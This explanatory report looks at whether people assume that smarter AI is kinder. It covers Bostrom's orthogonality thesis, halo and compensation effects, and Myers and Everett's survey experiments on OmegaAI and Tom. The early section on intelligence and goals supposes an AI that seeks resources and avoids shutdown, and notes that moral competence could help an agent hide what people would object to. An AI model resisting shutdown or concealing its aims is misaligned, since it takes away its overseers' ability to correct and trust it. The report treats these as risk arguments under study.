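# Do people assume that smarter AI is kinder AI, and does it affect how they see AI risk?

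## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The intelligence-morality inference is the conclusion that an agent is more moral because it is more intelligent. People can draw it about a colleague, a stranger or a machine. It matters especially for artificial intelligence, because companies keep making AI systems more capable, and many arguments about the dangers of AI depend on whether a more capable system will also be more benevolent. The inference gives people a reason to worry less as AI improves. Those who reject it need other grounds for reassurance, such as how developers train these systems and who controls them.

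The question is whether people who hear only that an AI has become far more intelligent also expect it to treat them better. This leaves out other reasons to expect good behaviour, such as hearing that a company has spent a year on safety training, or having used a chatbot and found it considerate. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, put the question in roughly this form to almost 4,000 people, most of them British. On the whole, they expected a smarter AI to be more moral. Whether that expectation is correct and whether it makes anyone less afraid of AI are separate questions.

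### Intelligence and goals

The best-known reason to doubt that smarter AI would be kinder is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at predicting, planning and choosing effective means to one's goals, whatever they are. In geometry, orthogonal axes are at right angles, and a point's position along one does not fix its position along the other.

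An AI could have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. If it becomes more intelligent, it will find faster algorithms, design better hardware and foresee more obstacles. None of this gives it a reason to give up this goal and start caring about people, because it uses its intelligence to pursue the goal it already has.

Bostrom also claims that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, an idea called instrumental convergence. The pi calculator could produce more digits if it had more computers, and it would produce none if someone switched it off, so it would have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. An AI like this could do great harm without malice, because people were in its way or had something it could use.

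Both claims matter most for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong calls an AI superhuman if it would outdo the best human at all or almost all tasks, from research to writing novels to running companies.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, not a prediction that very intelligent AI will have bad goals. Armstrong defends a narrower version. He argues only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist, not that goals and intelligence vary freely. He also sets aside some cases, such as goals too complicated for the agent to keep track of and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an AI that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay efficient for long. He grants that particular teams, with their own methods and aims, will build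 the first advanced AIs, so the goals they try to instil will probably fall within a small part of the possible range. For designers, the thesis is a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom, too, allows that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare.

So the thesis allows intelligence and good conduct to go together in practice. A carmaker can paint any model any colour and still sell most of its fastest cars in red. A buyer who knows only that one of its cars is fast should guess that it is red, but the same guess could fail with another carmaker, because speed doesn't determine colour. Myers and Everett think something similar is now true of AI, with more capable systems tending to match human moral judgements more closely, largely because developers train them to. If that is right, people who infer good behaviour from intelligence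 will often be correct about today's products but could be badly wrong about a system without that training.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Moral competence needs to be distinguished from moral motivation. Moral competence is knowing moral norms, predicting which acts do harm and explaining why an act is right or wrong. Moral motivation is caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Myers and Everett illustrate the difference with psychopathy. Some people with psychopathy are highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well. They can say what others would condemn and why, but feel little motivation to act accordingly.

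How contentious it is to infer that a smarter AI would be more moral depends on whether "moral" means moral competence or moral motivation. Moral competence consists largely of knowledge and prediction, and it would be odd if a far more intelligent system were no better at either. Even a believer in the orthogonality thesis can accept that. Moral motivation concerns what the agent wants, and the thesis is that intelligence does not determine this. Asking people only how moral an AI would be does not separate the two, since someone who answers "very" may mean that the AI would know right from wrong or that it would care about the difference. Moral competence is also not reassuring by itself, because an agent that can predict what people will object to is better able to hide it from them.

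### How people size up others, and machines

In psychology, warmth and competence are the two main dimensions on which people judge others. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) links them to the need to know, on meeting a stranger, whether the stranger has good or bad intentions and whether he or she can act on those intentions. Warmth includes friendliness, sincerity and morality. Competence here means general ability, including intelligence and skill, and is much broader than moral competence.

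The halo effect is the tendency of a good impression on one trait to raise ratings of other traits, so it would lead people to think a clever person is kind without any evidence of kindness. Fiske and colleagues report a modest positive correlation between ratings of warmth and competence when people judge individuals. For social groups, the relation often reverses. In every society that researchers had studied, people saw the rich as smart but not nice and the old as nice but not smart. This makes it hard to predict how people will judge AI. They may assume a smart AI is kind if they picture it as an individual, but may see it as competent and cold if they picture AI as a powerful class of outsiders.

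Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, can also lead people to infer that smarter AI is kinder. *On seeing human* (2007) presents a psychological theory of when people anthropomorphize more and when less. Someone who believes that clever humans tend to be decent, and who imagines an AI as humanlike, will expect a clever AI to be decent too. The halo effect can produce the same expectation in someone who doesn't imagine the AI as humanlike, as long as its intelligence makes a good impression.

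Trust needs similar care, because people can trust an AI more without thinking any better of its character. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. They name three grounds for it:

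- Ability: the skills that let the other party have influence in some particular area.
- Benevolence: the belief that the other party wants to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity: the belief that the other party keeps to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable.

Mayer and colleagues hold that ability, integrity and benevolence can vary independently, and they give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor who knows the profession and the company thoroughly can help the employee but may choose not to. Even if he is also honest, he may feel no attachment to the employee, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to him. A devoted mentor with no skill could damage the employee's career while trying to protect it.

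News that an AI has become more intelligent is directly about its ability. Anyone who also concludes that it wishes people well, or keeps to good principles, has made the intelligence-morality inference. A rise in trust is not enough to show that people make this inference, because they may just expect the system to make fewer mistakes. Applying Mayer and colleagues' model to AI is also complicated, because they meant it for parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own, and not everyone sees AI that way.

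### Four reasons for being unworried

People who are calm about AI may hold quite different beliefs. Four of them are easily confused:

- Smarter AI will be kinder. Intelligence brings good intentions with it, so a very intelligent AI will treat people well.
- AI will have no goals of its own. It is a tool, and it will do what people program or tell it to do.
- Developers will make AI safe. Dangerous systems are possible, but engineers, companies or regulators will deal with the problems as they come up.
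- AI is not intelligent enough to matter. It cannot do serious harm now and will not be able to for a long time.

Only the belief that smarter AI will be kinder involves the intelligence-morality inference. The four beliefs differ in how their holders might react to learning that AI will soon be far more intelligent than they had thought. Those who expect smarter AI to be kinder would have a new reason to relax. Those who think of AI as a tool could keep the same level of concern, since they would still see a more intelligent AI as a tool. Those who rely on developers may start to wonder whether the developers can keep up, and those who thought AI was too weak to matter should become more worried.

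People tend to mix these beliefs in actual arguments. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a catalogue of reasons to doubt that AI is dangerous, quotes the view that a massive superintelligence "will naturally be compassionate", or that humans will only build a compassionate one, or that an enhanced mind will keep the compassion it already had. Compassion comes from intelligence itself only in the first case. In the second it depends on the builders' choices, and in the third on the mind they started from.

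In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 31% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons they gave unprompted into themes, none of which is that AI would be kind. The most common, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems matter more. In the same group, 21.6% wrote that AI was not a threat yet, 8.8% that it would be under human control, and 5% that it was not capable of harm, typically because it lacked sentience or emotions.

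That is evidence that people who reject the statement are not mainly thinking that AI will be benevolent. It is weaker evidence that they don't believe it will be, because the statement invited a comparison with nuclear war, which many respondents made, and people don't always write down an assumption that seems obvious to them. The "not yet" answers may also have become outdated faster than the rest.

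Technologists who play down the risk can also do so without claiming that AI will be kind. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. One example is from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued that personal AI assistants would filter out manipulative AI much as spam filters catch junk mail, and that new techniques would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Because his argument is about countermeasures, it would hold just as well if the attacking AI were smart and unkind.

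### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct test of the inference is a vignette experiment, in which people read different versions of a short description and then give ratings. If people are randomly assigned to read about either a highly intelligent AI or a less intelligent one, a reliable difference in how moral they think it is must come from the description. In an augmentation design, people rate an agent before and after one of its traits suddenly increases, which is closer to asking what they expect when an existing AI gets smarter. In both designs, people rate an imaginary agent on a questionnaire, and they may respond differently to a system they actually use. Studies of anthropomorphism and perceived warmth help address this when they deal with real AI systems. Experiments on how people judge one another can show whether people make the inference generally or only about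 machines.

Researchers often report the size of such differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose that people rate the morality of a less intelligent AI at 3.0 out of 7 on average and that of a more intelligent AI at 4.2, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for each. Then d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is 1.2 / 1.5, or 0.8, which is conventionally considered large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of the more intelligent AI is higher than about 79% of the ratings of the less intelligent one. If d were 0.2, which is conventionally considered small, it would be higher than about 58% of them.

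An opinion poll with a representative sample can estimate how many people expect a superintelligence to treat humans well or badly, but it cannot isolate how much the AI's intelligence affects that expectation. Polls and experiments can seem to contradict each other when they do not. For example, someone may expect AI in general to behave badly but expect a smarter AI to behave somewhat less badly. In an experiment, that person's ratings would support the claim that people assume smarter AI is kinder, while a poll would count the same person as worried.

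The evidence on technologists consists of surveys, interviews and public statements. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts on their beliefs about safety and how different arguments shifted their views. Sources like these can reveal reasons that a yes-or-no poll would miss, but people in public debate leave many of their reasons unstated. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their podcast interviews rested on at least one unstated premise.

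Evidence about what people believe cannot settle whether smarter AI is kinder. That depends on philosophical argument and on tests of how AI systems behave as they become more capable. The practical effects of the belief also need separate evidence, from studies of trust and support for regulation, and from experiments that record whether people follow an AI's advice or change their minds after talking to it.

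## Experiments on how people judge the character of clever people

People have far more practice judging one another than judging machines, and they may carry their habits over to AI. If they generally assume that clever people are good, they might well assume the same about AI. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how judgements of ability and character affect each other. They have found that cleverness sometimes improves people's opinion of someone's character and sometimes worsens it.

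### The halo effect

Edward Thorndike named the halo effect. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), he examined correlations between army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character (including qualities such as loyalty and selflessness). A correlation runs from −1 to +1. It is 0 when two ratings have no tendency to rise or fall together, and +1 when they do so perfectly.

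The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.64 with ratings of character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. Clever cadets are unlikely to have had so much better physiques. The judge probably had a general opinion of each cadet that influenced every rating. Thorndike drew that conclusion about the officers, objecting that the correlations were "too high and too even".

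The figure for character does not establish that the judge inferred good character from intelligence, though it is consistent with that. The judge may have liked some cadets and rated them higher on both traits, or the more intelligent cadets may really have had better characters.

An experiment can avoid the second problem by keeping the person the same. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 University of Michigan students one of two videotaped interviews with the same instructor, a Belgian with a fairly strong accent. In one he was friendly and said he enjoyed class discussion. In the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale, students' liking for him averaged 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one.

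Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group found his accent appealing, but nearly all of the second group found it irritating. When 34 other students watched the tapes without sound, they rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions, so the soundtrack must have caused the difference.

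The students did not realise this had happened. Most of those Nisbett and Wilson asked denied that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. So if a halo affects how people see AI, asking them why they feel reassured may not reveal it.

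*When You're Hot, You're Hot!* reports an experiment that comes closer to this question than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose students did not rate the instructor's intelligence or morality. Participants who had heard that a lecturer was warm thought him a more effective teacher than those who had heard that he was cold. Half of each group were told that he taught physical education and the rest that he taught social psychology, but this made no difference to how they saw him. The supposedly more intellectual job therefore did not make him seem warmer, though a job title is only a weak hint of intelligence.

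Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan (1968) asked participants to sort 64 traits into piles that were likely to occur in the same person. They then used a statistical method to map the traits, placing them closer together the more often participants had put them in the same pile. A single dimension from good to bad described the map reasonably well, but two dimensions, one from socially good to bad and the other from intellectually good to bad, fitted better. Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt, in *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception* (2019), give the correlation between the two as 0.39. People thus expected social and intellectual virtues to go together, but only loosely, since a correlation of this size means that the two dimensions share about 15% of their variation.

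### The compensation effect

Most research on the halo effect tests what people infer from a pleasant manner or a good overall impression. To learn what people infer from competence, researchers have to vary competence and measure how other ratings change. *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment* (Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues, 2005) did this with imaginary groups and found that people could rate a more competent group as less warm.

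In the procedure described in *The Dimensional Compensation Model* (Yzerbyt, 2018), participants read descriptions of 32 behaviours, 16 by members of a Blue group and 16 by members of a Green group. In the version that varied competence, eight of each group's behaviours were about competence. Six of the eight were favourable for one group, and six were unfavourable for the other. Each group also had two warm behaviours, two cold ones and four neutral ones. Participants sorted the behaviours by group, reread them, wrote a short description of each group and then rated both.

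Participants had the same evidence about both groups' warmth, but they rated the more competent group as less warm. Psychologists call this the compensation effect. Likewise, when the experimenters varied warmth instead, participants rated the warmer group as less competent. The larger the difference participants saw between the groups on one trait, the larger the opposite difference they tended to see on the other.

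In *Direct and indirect dimensional compensation*, Schmitz and Yzerbyt repeated the experiment with 414 Americans. Some participants read about two groups that differed in competence, and others about two groups that differed in warmth. A member of the competent group might have written a program to solve a hard calculus problem, while a member of the incompetent group might have lost several bicycles by forgetting to lock them. Participants rated the group that was better on one dimension lower on the other, at an average of 4.69 on a seven-point scale against 5.05 for the other group. The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.3.

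The effect was much larger when the participants belonged to the groups themselves. Schmitz and Yzerbyt gave 93 students a bogus personality test and told them it had placed them in one of the two groups. On average, the students rated the competent group 3.11 for warmth and the less competent group 4.48, an effect size (d) of about 1. Members of both groups rated the competent group as less warm.

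Participants may have had different reasons. People in the less competent group can protect their self-esteem by thinking of themselves as nicer, and people in the competent group may agree so as not to seem arrogant. Someone who belongs to neither group may find it fairer for each to be good at something. To reduce the influence of politeness, Schmitz and Yzerbyt also timed how quickly participants could pair each group with words for warmth and competence. Outside observers still associated warmth with the less competent group, though only slightly, and so did that group's own members. Members of the competent group did not, which suggests that they had called the other group warmer on the questionnaire partly to make a good impression.

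### When people expect a halo and when a trade-off

Like Fiske and colleagues, In-Mind's *Social Judgment* describes a halo effect for individuals, who seem warmer when they seem competent, and a trade-off between warmth and competence for groups. The experiments suggest that whether people compare two targets matters more than whether the targets are individuals or groups. Judd and James-Hawkins's team also found compensation, in which the more competent target is rated less warm, when participants compared two individuals. When participants rated only one group, those who had read about the competent group rated it slightly warmer than others rated the incompetent one.

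Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt found both a positive and a negative link between perceived intelligence and warmth using the same 50 photographs of faces. In their first study, 68 people rated every face on one trait, then rated them all on the other. The faces that looked more intelligent on average also looked warmer. In the second study, 33 people rated each face on both traits before moving to the next, and the faces that looked more intelligent looked less warm. The researchers explain the reversal by suggesting that people who rate one trait at a time judge which faces make a better impression, whereas people who rate both together judge whether each face is more clever than warm. The second study was small, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two tasks, so differences between the samples may have contributed to the reversal.

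In both studies, people who gave the faces higher intelligence ratings overall also gave them higher warmth ratings. They may have had a more positive view of others or just tended to use the upper end of the scale. Similarly, if survey respondents who think AI is more intelligent also think it is more moral, the correlation may arise because some people give higher ratings in general. Those same people could still believe that the most intelligent AI systems are the least warm.

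Judgments of warmth and competence also depend on what people are comparing. Yzerbyt recounts a study in which participants saw Canada as more competent than warm when they had just rated Brazil, and as more warm than competent after rating Japan.

Compensation also depends on a difference in status and on the absence of conflict. In another experiment that Yzerbyt describes, psychology students compared themselves with students in fields of higher, equal or lower status. When nothing was at stake, they conceded competence to the higher-status students and claimed warmth for themselves. Other participants heard that the rival department might take over the psychology building. They favoured their own group on both dimensions, and when the rivals had higher status, they exaggerated the difference in warmth most. So a threat from a more capable group made people less willing to admit its competence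 and more inclined to see it as cold.

At least one finding complicates the idea that compensation requires an explicit comparison. Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt cite work by Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske (2012) on what the latter called an innuendo effect. When people learned only about someone's warmth or only about their competence, they tended to assume that the other quality pointed the opposite way. Praising a person only for being clever can therefore suggest that they are not kind. It is unclear why this happened when the 2005 experiments found a slight halo around the single competent group. Perhaps people treat a description as a hint when they think that someone chose what to leave out.

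### Cleverness in good and bad people

Warmth also differs somewhat from morality. Many compensation experiments asked how sociable, friendly or caring a group was, and a person can be unfriendly without being dishonest. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart* (2016), argue that people judge morality and sociability separately. They asked two samples, of 507 and 414 people, to rate people they knew, including some they disliked or did not respect. In a statistical analysis, the traits fell into three clusters: morality, sociability and competence. The compensation effect may therefore mean that people expect the cleverer of two groups to be less sociable, but not less moral. Yzerbyt lists as an open question whether compensation applies equally to sociability and morality.

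Landy and colleagues mainly argue that a person's morality indicates what goals he is likely to have, while his competence and sociability indicate how likely he is to achieve them. People should therefore welcome honesty in anyone, but intelligence only in someone with good intentions, since intelligence makes a thief more likely to succeed.

Earlier studies had found something similar. Peeters (1992) reported that people wanted their friends to be practical and industrious and their enemies not to be, but wanted both to be trustworthy. Wojciszke and colleagues (1998) found that people thought even worse of someone with immoral goals if he was highly competent. However, the competent characters in that experiment also succeeded. For example, one got a stranded woman's car going, while his incompetent counterpart tried and failed. Participants may have been reacting to the outcome rather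 than to the man's ability.

To remove this problem, Landy and colleagues described only people's traits, not their achievements. They still found that competence and sociability counted strongly in favour of moral people, but less or not at all in favour of immoral ones. Chicago Booth's *Morality* summarises one experiment in which participants imagined moral and immoral acquaintances. They wanted the moral ones to be sociable and competent, and the immoral ones to be neither.

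This finding is about how much people value intelligence once they have a view of someone's character, so it does not show what they infer about character from intelligence alone. It does suggest a limit on the halo effect, in which a good impression spreads to other traits. Intelligence may make a good impression in a stranger but not in someone people already distrust, and then there would be no good impression to spread.

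People also infer ability from character. In *Unethical and Inept?* (2018), Stellar and Willer report six studies in which 1,567 participants judged people who had committed hypothetical transgressions, cheated on laboratory tasks or acted selfishly. Participants thought these people less competent because of their conduct, despite believing that morality and competence are independent. Myers and Everett note in their summary of the work that participants also said moral character should be irrelevant to job performance.

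The drop was largest for social competence, which makes some sense because a person who offends others may not have understood what they would mind. Myers and Everett suggest that perceived social intelligence may link general competence to morality, because behaving well depends partly on understanding norms. People might not make the reverse inference as readily, since someone could think that cheats are foolish without thinking that clever people are honest.

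### Superhuman intelligence

All the people in these studies had abilities within the normal human range, but Koverola and colleagues (2022) studied judgements of people who had gained superhuman cognitive ability through neurotechnology (technology that acts on the brain). According to Myers and Everett, participants associated this enhancement with immorality and saw the people who had it as less human.

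That is the opposite of a halo effect. In one respect, the case resembles advanced AI more closely than a clever lecturer does, because the intelligence is artificial and beyond human limits. But participants may have disapproved of enhanced people for seeming to cheat or tamper with human nature, without thinking that high intelligence makes anyone worse. The objection about cheating might not apply to an AI, which has not enhanced itself to get ahead of its colleagues.

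### What these findings predict about AI

If people judge AI as they judge one another, the halo effect predicts that someone who hears about a single impressive AI will also expect it to be kinder, even if they know nothing about its motives. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect, in which people fill in traits they know little about, from a strong one, which changes how people see traits they can observe. The weak effect would be enough to produce this expectation, since most people have little direct evidence of what an AI would want.

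The compensation effect predicts the opposite for people who compare AI with humanity. They belong to the less competent group, or expect to, and it would be comforting to think that humans are at least warmer than machines. Schmitz and Yzerbyt's timing test suggests that people in this position believe this and are not just being polite. If they also see AI as a threat to their jobs or safety, the experiment with the psychology building suggests that they will judge it to be even colder.

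The design of a study could therefore affect its result. A halo is most likely to appear in a vignette experiment where each participant reads about one AI, although a description that mentions only intelligence might work as an innuendo. Showing participants a clever AI and a less clever one side by side should favour compensation, as should asking about intelligence and warmth together. The result is harder to predict in an augmentation design, where people rate the same AI before and after it becomes more intelligent, because they are comparing two stages of one agent rather than two separate agents.

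Landy and colleagues' results also suggest that making an AI smarter will make people's existing attitudes toward it more extreme. People who think the AI has good goals would welcome the change, and people who think it has bad goals would be more alarmed, even if neither group changed its mind about the goals. Asking people how dangerous the AI is would reveal this effect, but asking how moral it is might not.

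If Stellar and Willer's findings extend to AI, people should think less of an AI's abilities after it does something wrong. Users deceived by a very capable system might think it defective and underestimate it. If social understanding is what connects judgements of ability and morality, a rise in an AI's intelligence should also raise its perceived moral competence more than its perceived moral motivation.

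Koverola and colleagues' result raises the possibility that people might think better of an AI's character as it approaches human ability, but worse of it once it goes far beyond. If so, an experiment that stopped at human level would find a halo effect even if people polled about superintelligence said they feared it.

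## Experiments on whether a smarter AI is expected to be more moral

Research on how people judge one another suggests that a smarter AI could seem either kinder or colder. Myers and Everett have run the most direct test so far. In nine studies, about 3,900 British adults recruited online read a short description of an AI or a person and said how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the AI or person to be. Myers and Everett preregistered the studies, recording their predictions and planned analyses beforehand, though their supplement is inconsistent about whether they did this for Study 1a.

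In all nine studies, participants expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral. But the size of the difference varied a lot, and participants did not reliably expect a smarter AI to be safer.

### What participants read

Four of the nine were pilot studies. In Pilot A, 331 people read what experts supposedly predict about AI. One version said that AI would probably become far smarter than the smartest human, and the other said that it could never become smart in the way people are. In Pilot B, 374 people read about a fictional system called OmegaAI, which either proposed a promising vaccine or produced biological nonsense. Those who read about the successful system thought it more moral, but they had also just read that its work could save lives. Myers and Everett noticed this problem and described intelligence in general terms from then on.

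Pilots C and D used an augmentation design, in which a breakthrough in machine learning made OmegaAI either "super intelligent" or "super moral". Before the breakthrough, OmegaAI was comparable to ChatGPT in Pilot C. In Pilot D, it was a first attempt at an autonomous AI, no better than current models and sometimes worse.

The main studies added a human for comparison. In Study 1a, 695 participants each read one description of either OmegaAI or a man named Tom. In the versions about intelligence, experts had tested the agent and found its intelligence either extremely high or very low. Tom's friends, or independent testers of OmegaAI, agreed with the experts. Participants were asked to assume that these assessments were entirely correct. Other participants read the same kind of description about morality.

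Study 1b changed this to an augmentation design with 739 people. Participants in the intelligence version first rated either OmegaAI or Tom, described as having very low intelligence. They then read that a machine learning breakthrough had drastically increased OmegaAI's intelligence, or that a pill had raised Tom's to a superhuman level, and rated OmegaAI or Tom again.

"Intelligence" can suggest wisdom or good judgement in everyday speech, so someone who understands it that way might reasonably expect an intelligent AI to behave well. Myers and Everett therefore added a definition close to Bostrom's instrumental rationality in Studies 2a, 2b and 3. They told participants to think only of the agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it was working towards.

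They also replaced their single question about morality with three on moral competence and three on moral motivation.

### Knowing more and caring more

Study 2b is the clearest example. Of its 362 participants, 170 rated OmegaAI and 192 rated Tom. OmegaAI's average rating for moral motivation rose from 2.76 out of 7 when it had very low intelligence to 4.51 after the breakthrough, an increase of 1.75 points. Tom's average rose from 3.94 to 4.78, an increase of 0.84 points, which is 0.91 points less than OmegaAI's.

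Myers and Everett report effect sizes of d = 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. Because the same people gave both ratings, d here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. For OmegaAI, the average change was 1.75 and the standard deviation was about 1.64, which gives 1.07. These figures are not directly comparable with a d from a study in which separate groups read different descriptions, because that d uses a different divisor.

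Moral competence rose further, from 2.22 to 4.73 for OmegaAI and from 3.22 to 5.63 for Tom. The rise in moral motivation is the more contentious result. Participants expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to care more, even though they had read that intelligence meant only skill at achieving goals.

Participants may not have kept strictly to that definition, because Myers and Everett added it to the vignettes from the earlier studies, which described intelligence more broadly. Participants rated the agents as more intelligent after the breakthrough, but this does not show that they had set aside the everyday meaning of the word.

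In Study 3, Myers and Everett asked 365 people outright what a rise in intelligence would do. Participants read about the same kind of breakthrough and then used sliders to show how it had affected each trait, from −50 (drastically reduced) through 0 (no change) to +50 (drastically increased). The averages for OmegaAI were:

| Trait | Expected change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | +43.1 | 4.45 |
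| Moral competence | +19.5 | 1.25 |
| Trustworthiness | +18.1 | 0.78 |
| Moral motivation | +14.2 | 0.92 |
| Danger | +12.8 | 0.46 |

So people will say explicitly that becoming more intelligent would make an AI care more. In the other studies, participants could have rated the smarter AI higher without having any view about causation.

Study 3 did not replicate the finding that people expect intelligence to increase an AI's moral motivation more than a person's. Participants expected a change of +11.8 for Tom and +14.2 for OmegaAI, which is not a reliable difference. The gap in Study 2b is probably due largely to the different starting points. Participants thought a very unintelligent Tom would be only slightly less caring than the average person, but that a very unintelligent OmegaAI would care little about anyone. Even after its larger gain, OmegaAI's rating was slightly below Tom's.

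Myers and Everett suggest that people see morality as natural and intuitive in humans, so a human like Tom doesn't need to be very intelligent to be decent. On this view, a machine has no such intuitions and would have to work out what is right by reasoning.

Participants might also have given an unintelligent AI a low rating because they thought it incapable of caring about anything, rather than selfish or cruel. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AIs and 12 other entities, and those rated higher in mental agency (roughly, the ability to think and plan) also tended to be rated higher in moral agency, the capacity to act rightly or wrongly. If participants in Study 2b thought this way, part of the rise in moral motivation ratings came from seeing OmegaAI as capable of having motives at all. They would still be inferring morality from intelligence, but less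 naively than if they assumed that clever machines are kind.

### How moral people expect a smarter AI to be

The table below gives ratings of the AI from the eight studies that used the seven-point scales. Each cell lists the less intelligent AI first and the more intelligent one second. For Studies 2a and 2b, the morality column gives moral motivation.

| Study | The two AIs | Morality | Trust | Danger |
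|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Future AI in pessimistic and optimistic forecasts | 2.57, 3.20 | 3.26, 3.80 | 4.05, 5.08 |
| Pilot B | Failed and successful vaccine designer | 2.72, 3.65 | 3.10, 4.63 | 4.39, 4.07 |
| Pilot C | ChatGPT-like AI before and after breakthrough | 3.22, 3.46 | 3.82, 3.64 | 4.06, 4.89 |
| Pilot D | Basic autonomous AI before and after breakthrough | 2.68, 3.12 | 2.96, 3.37 | 3.92, 4.81 |
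| Study 1a | Very low and extremely high intelligence | 2.55, 3.49 | 2.70, 4.29 | 4.38, 4.39 |
| Study 1b | Very low intelligence, then breakthrough | 2.43, 3.54 | 2.49, 4.29 | 4.49, 4.51 |
| Study 2a | Very low and extremely high intelligence | 2.77, 4.03 | 2.51, 4.48 | 4.60, 4.49 |
| Study 2b | Very low intelligence, then breakthrough | 2.76, 4.51 | 2.48, 4.52 | 4.68, 4.31 |

Pilot C comes closest to the situation people are in, where an AI they already know about gets much smarter. Its result was also the weakest, with moral ratings rising by 0.24 points (d = 0.22), compared with 1.11 points in Study 1b, where OmegaAI started with very low intelligence.

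Participants may have inferred morality from intelligence about as strongly in Pilot C as in Study 1b. Those in Pilot C already thought OmegaAI fairly intelligent, and the breakthrough raised their rating of its intelligence by only 0.95 points, compared with 3.42 in Study 1b. For each point of increase in perceived intelligence, perceived morality rose by 0.25 points in Pilot C and 0.32 in Study 1b. The large effects in the main studies therefore depend partly on starting with an AI much less capable than any that people use now. A seven-point scale also leaves little room for the difference between a good chatbot and a superintelligence.

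Pilot C provides some evidence on whether people think worse of an AI once it exceeds human ability, which Koverola and colleagues' work on enhanced humans left open. Participants thought OmegaAI was about as intelligent as a human before the breakthrough and clearly more intelligent afterwards. Their moral ratings still went up slightly.

Participants in Study 1b thought Tom slightly more moral for becoming superhumanly intelligent by taking a pill (4.22 against 3.99). This makes the conflict with Koverola and colleagues harder to explain. If people disapprove of enhanced humans because enhancement seems unnatural, as Myers and Everett suggest, they should have disapproved of Tom too. Perhaps the pill seemed more like a treatment than an enhancement because he had started with very low intelligence.

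Participants usually rated even the more intelligent AI as less moral than an average human. Myers and Everett also asked them to compare the two directly, on a scale from −3 (much less moral) to +3 (much more moral). In all four pilots and in Studies 1a and 1b, the more intelligent AI's average ratings were between −1.16 and −0.54. Participants rated it about equal to the average human in moral motivation in Study 2a, and slightly higher only in Study 2b, at +0.35.

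Most of the evidence therefore suggests that people expect a smarter AI to be less morally deficient, not that they expect it to be good. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 people rated how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence. Their average rating was 2.62, a little below the midpoint of 3 ("somewhat" likely).

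### Trust

Participants trusted the more intelligent AI more in eight of the nine studies. In Study 2b, OmegaAI's trustworthiness rating rose from 2.48 to 4.52 (d = 1.05), while Tom's rose only from 4.29 to 4.48, which could easily have been chance. Myers and Everett write that intelligence increased trust across all the studies, but their figures for Pilot C show a small fall, from 3.82 to 3.64. People have an obvious reason to trust an AI more when it goes from nearly useless to competent, but the AI in Pilot C was already as good as ChatGPT before it was made superintelligent.

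Study 3 gives some indication that participants were thinking more of the agent's intentions than of its abilities. Myers and Everett took the changes that participants expected in moral competence and moral motivation, and used them together to predict the change participants expected in trustworthiness. Each extra point of moral motivation went with 0.66 points more trust, and each extra point of moral competence went with 0.22 points less.

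Taken alone, a larger expected gain in moral competence went with more trust in OmegaAI, so the negative figure for competence does not mean that people dislike AI that understands morality. The figure compares people who expected the same gain in motivation. Among them, those who expected a larger gain in competence trusted OmegaAI less. Myers and Everett suggest that these people pictured an agent that knew more about morality without caring more about it, and found it suspicious. Study 3 did not vary motivation separately, so these are only associations among answers that the same people gave in one sitting.

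### Danger

If people thought that a smarter AI would be kinder and drew the obvious conclusion, they should also have thought it less dangerous. The results were much less consistent than those for morality:

- Danger rose in Pilots A, C and D, by between 0.8 and 1.1 points, and participants in Study 3 also expected it to rise.
- It stayed almost the same in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a.
- It fell in Pilot B and Study 2b, by about 0.3 and 0.4 points.

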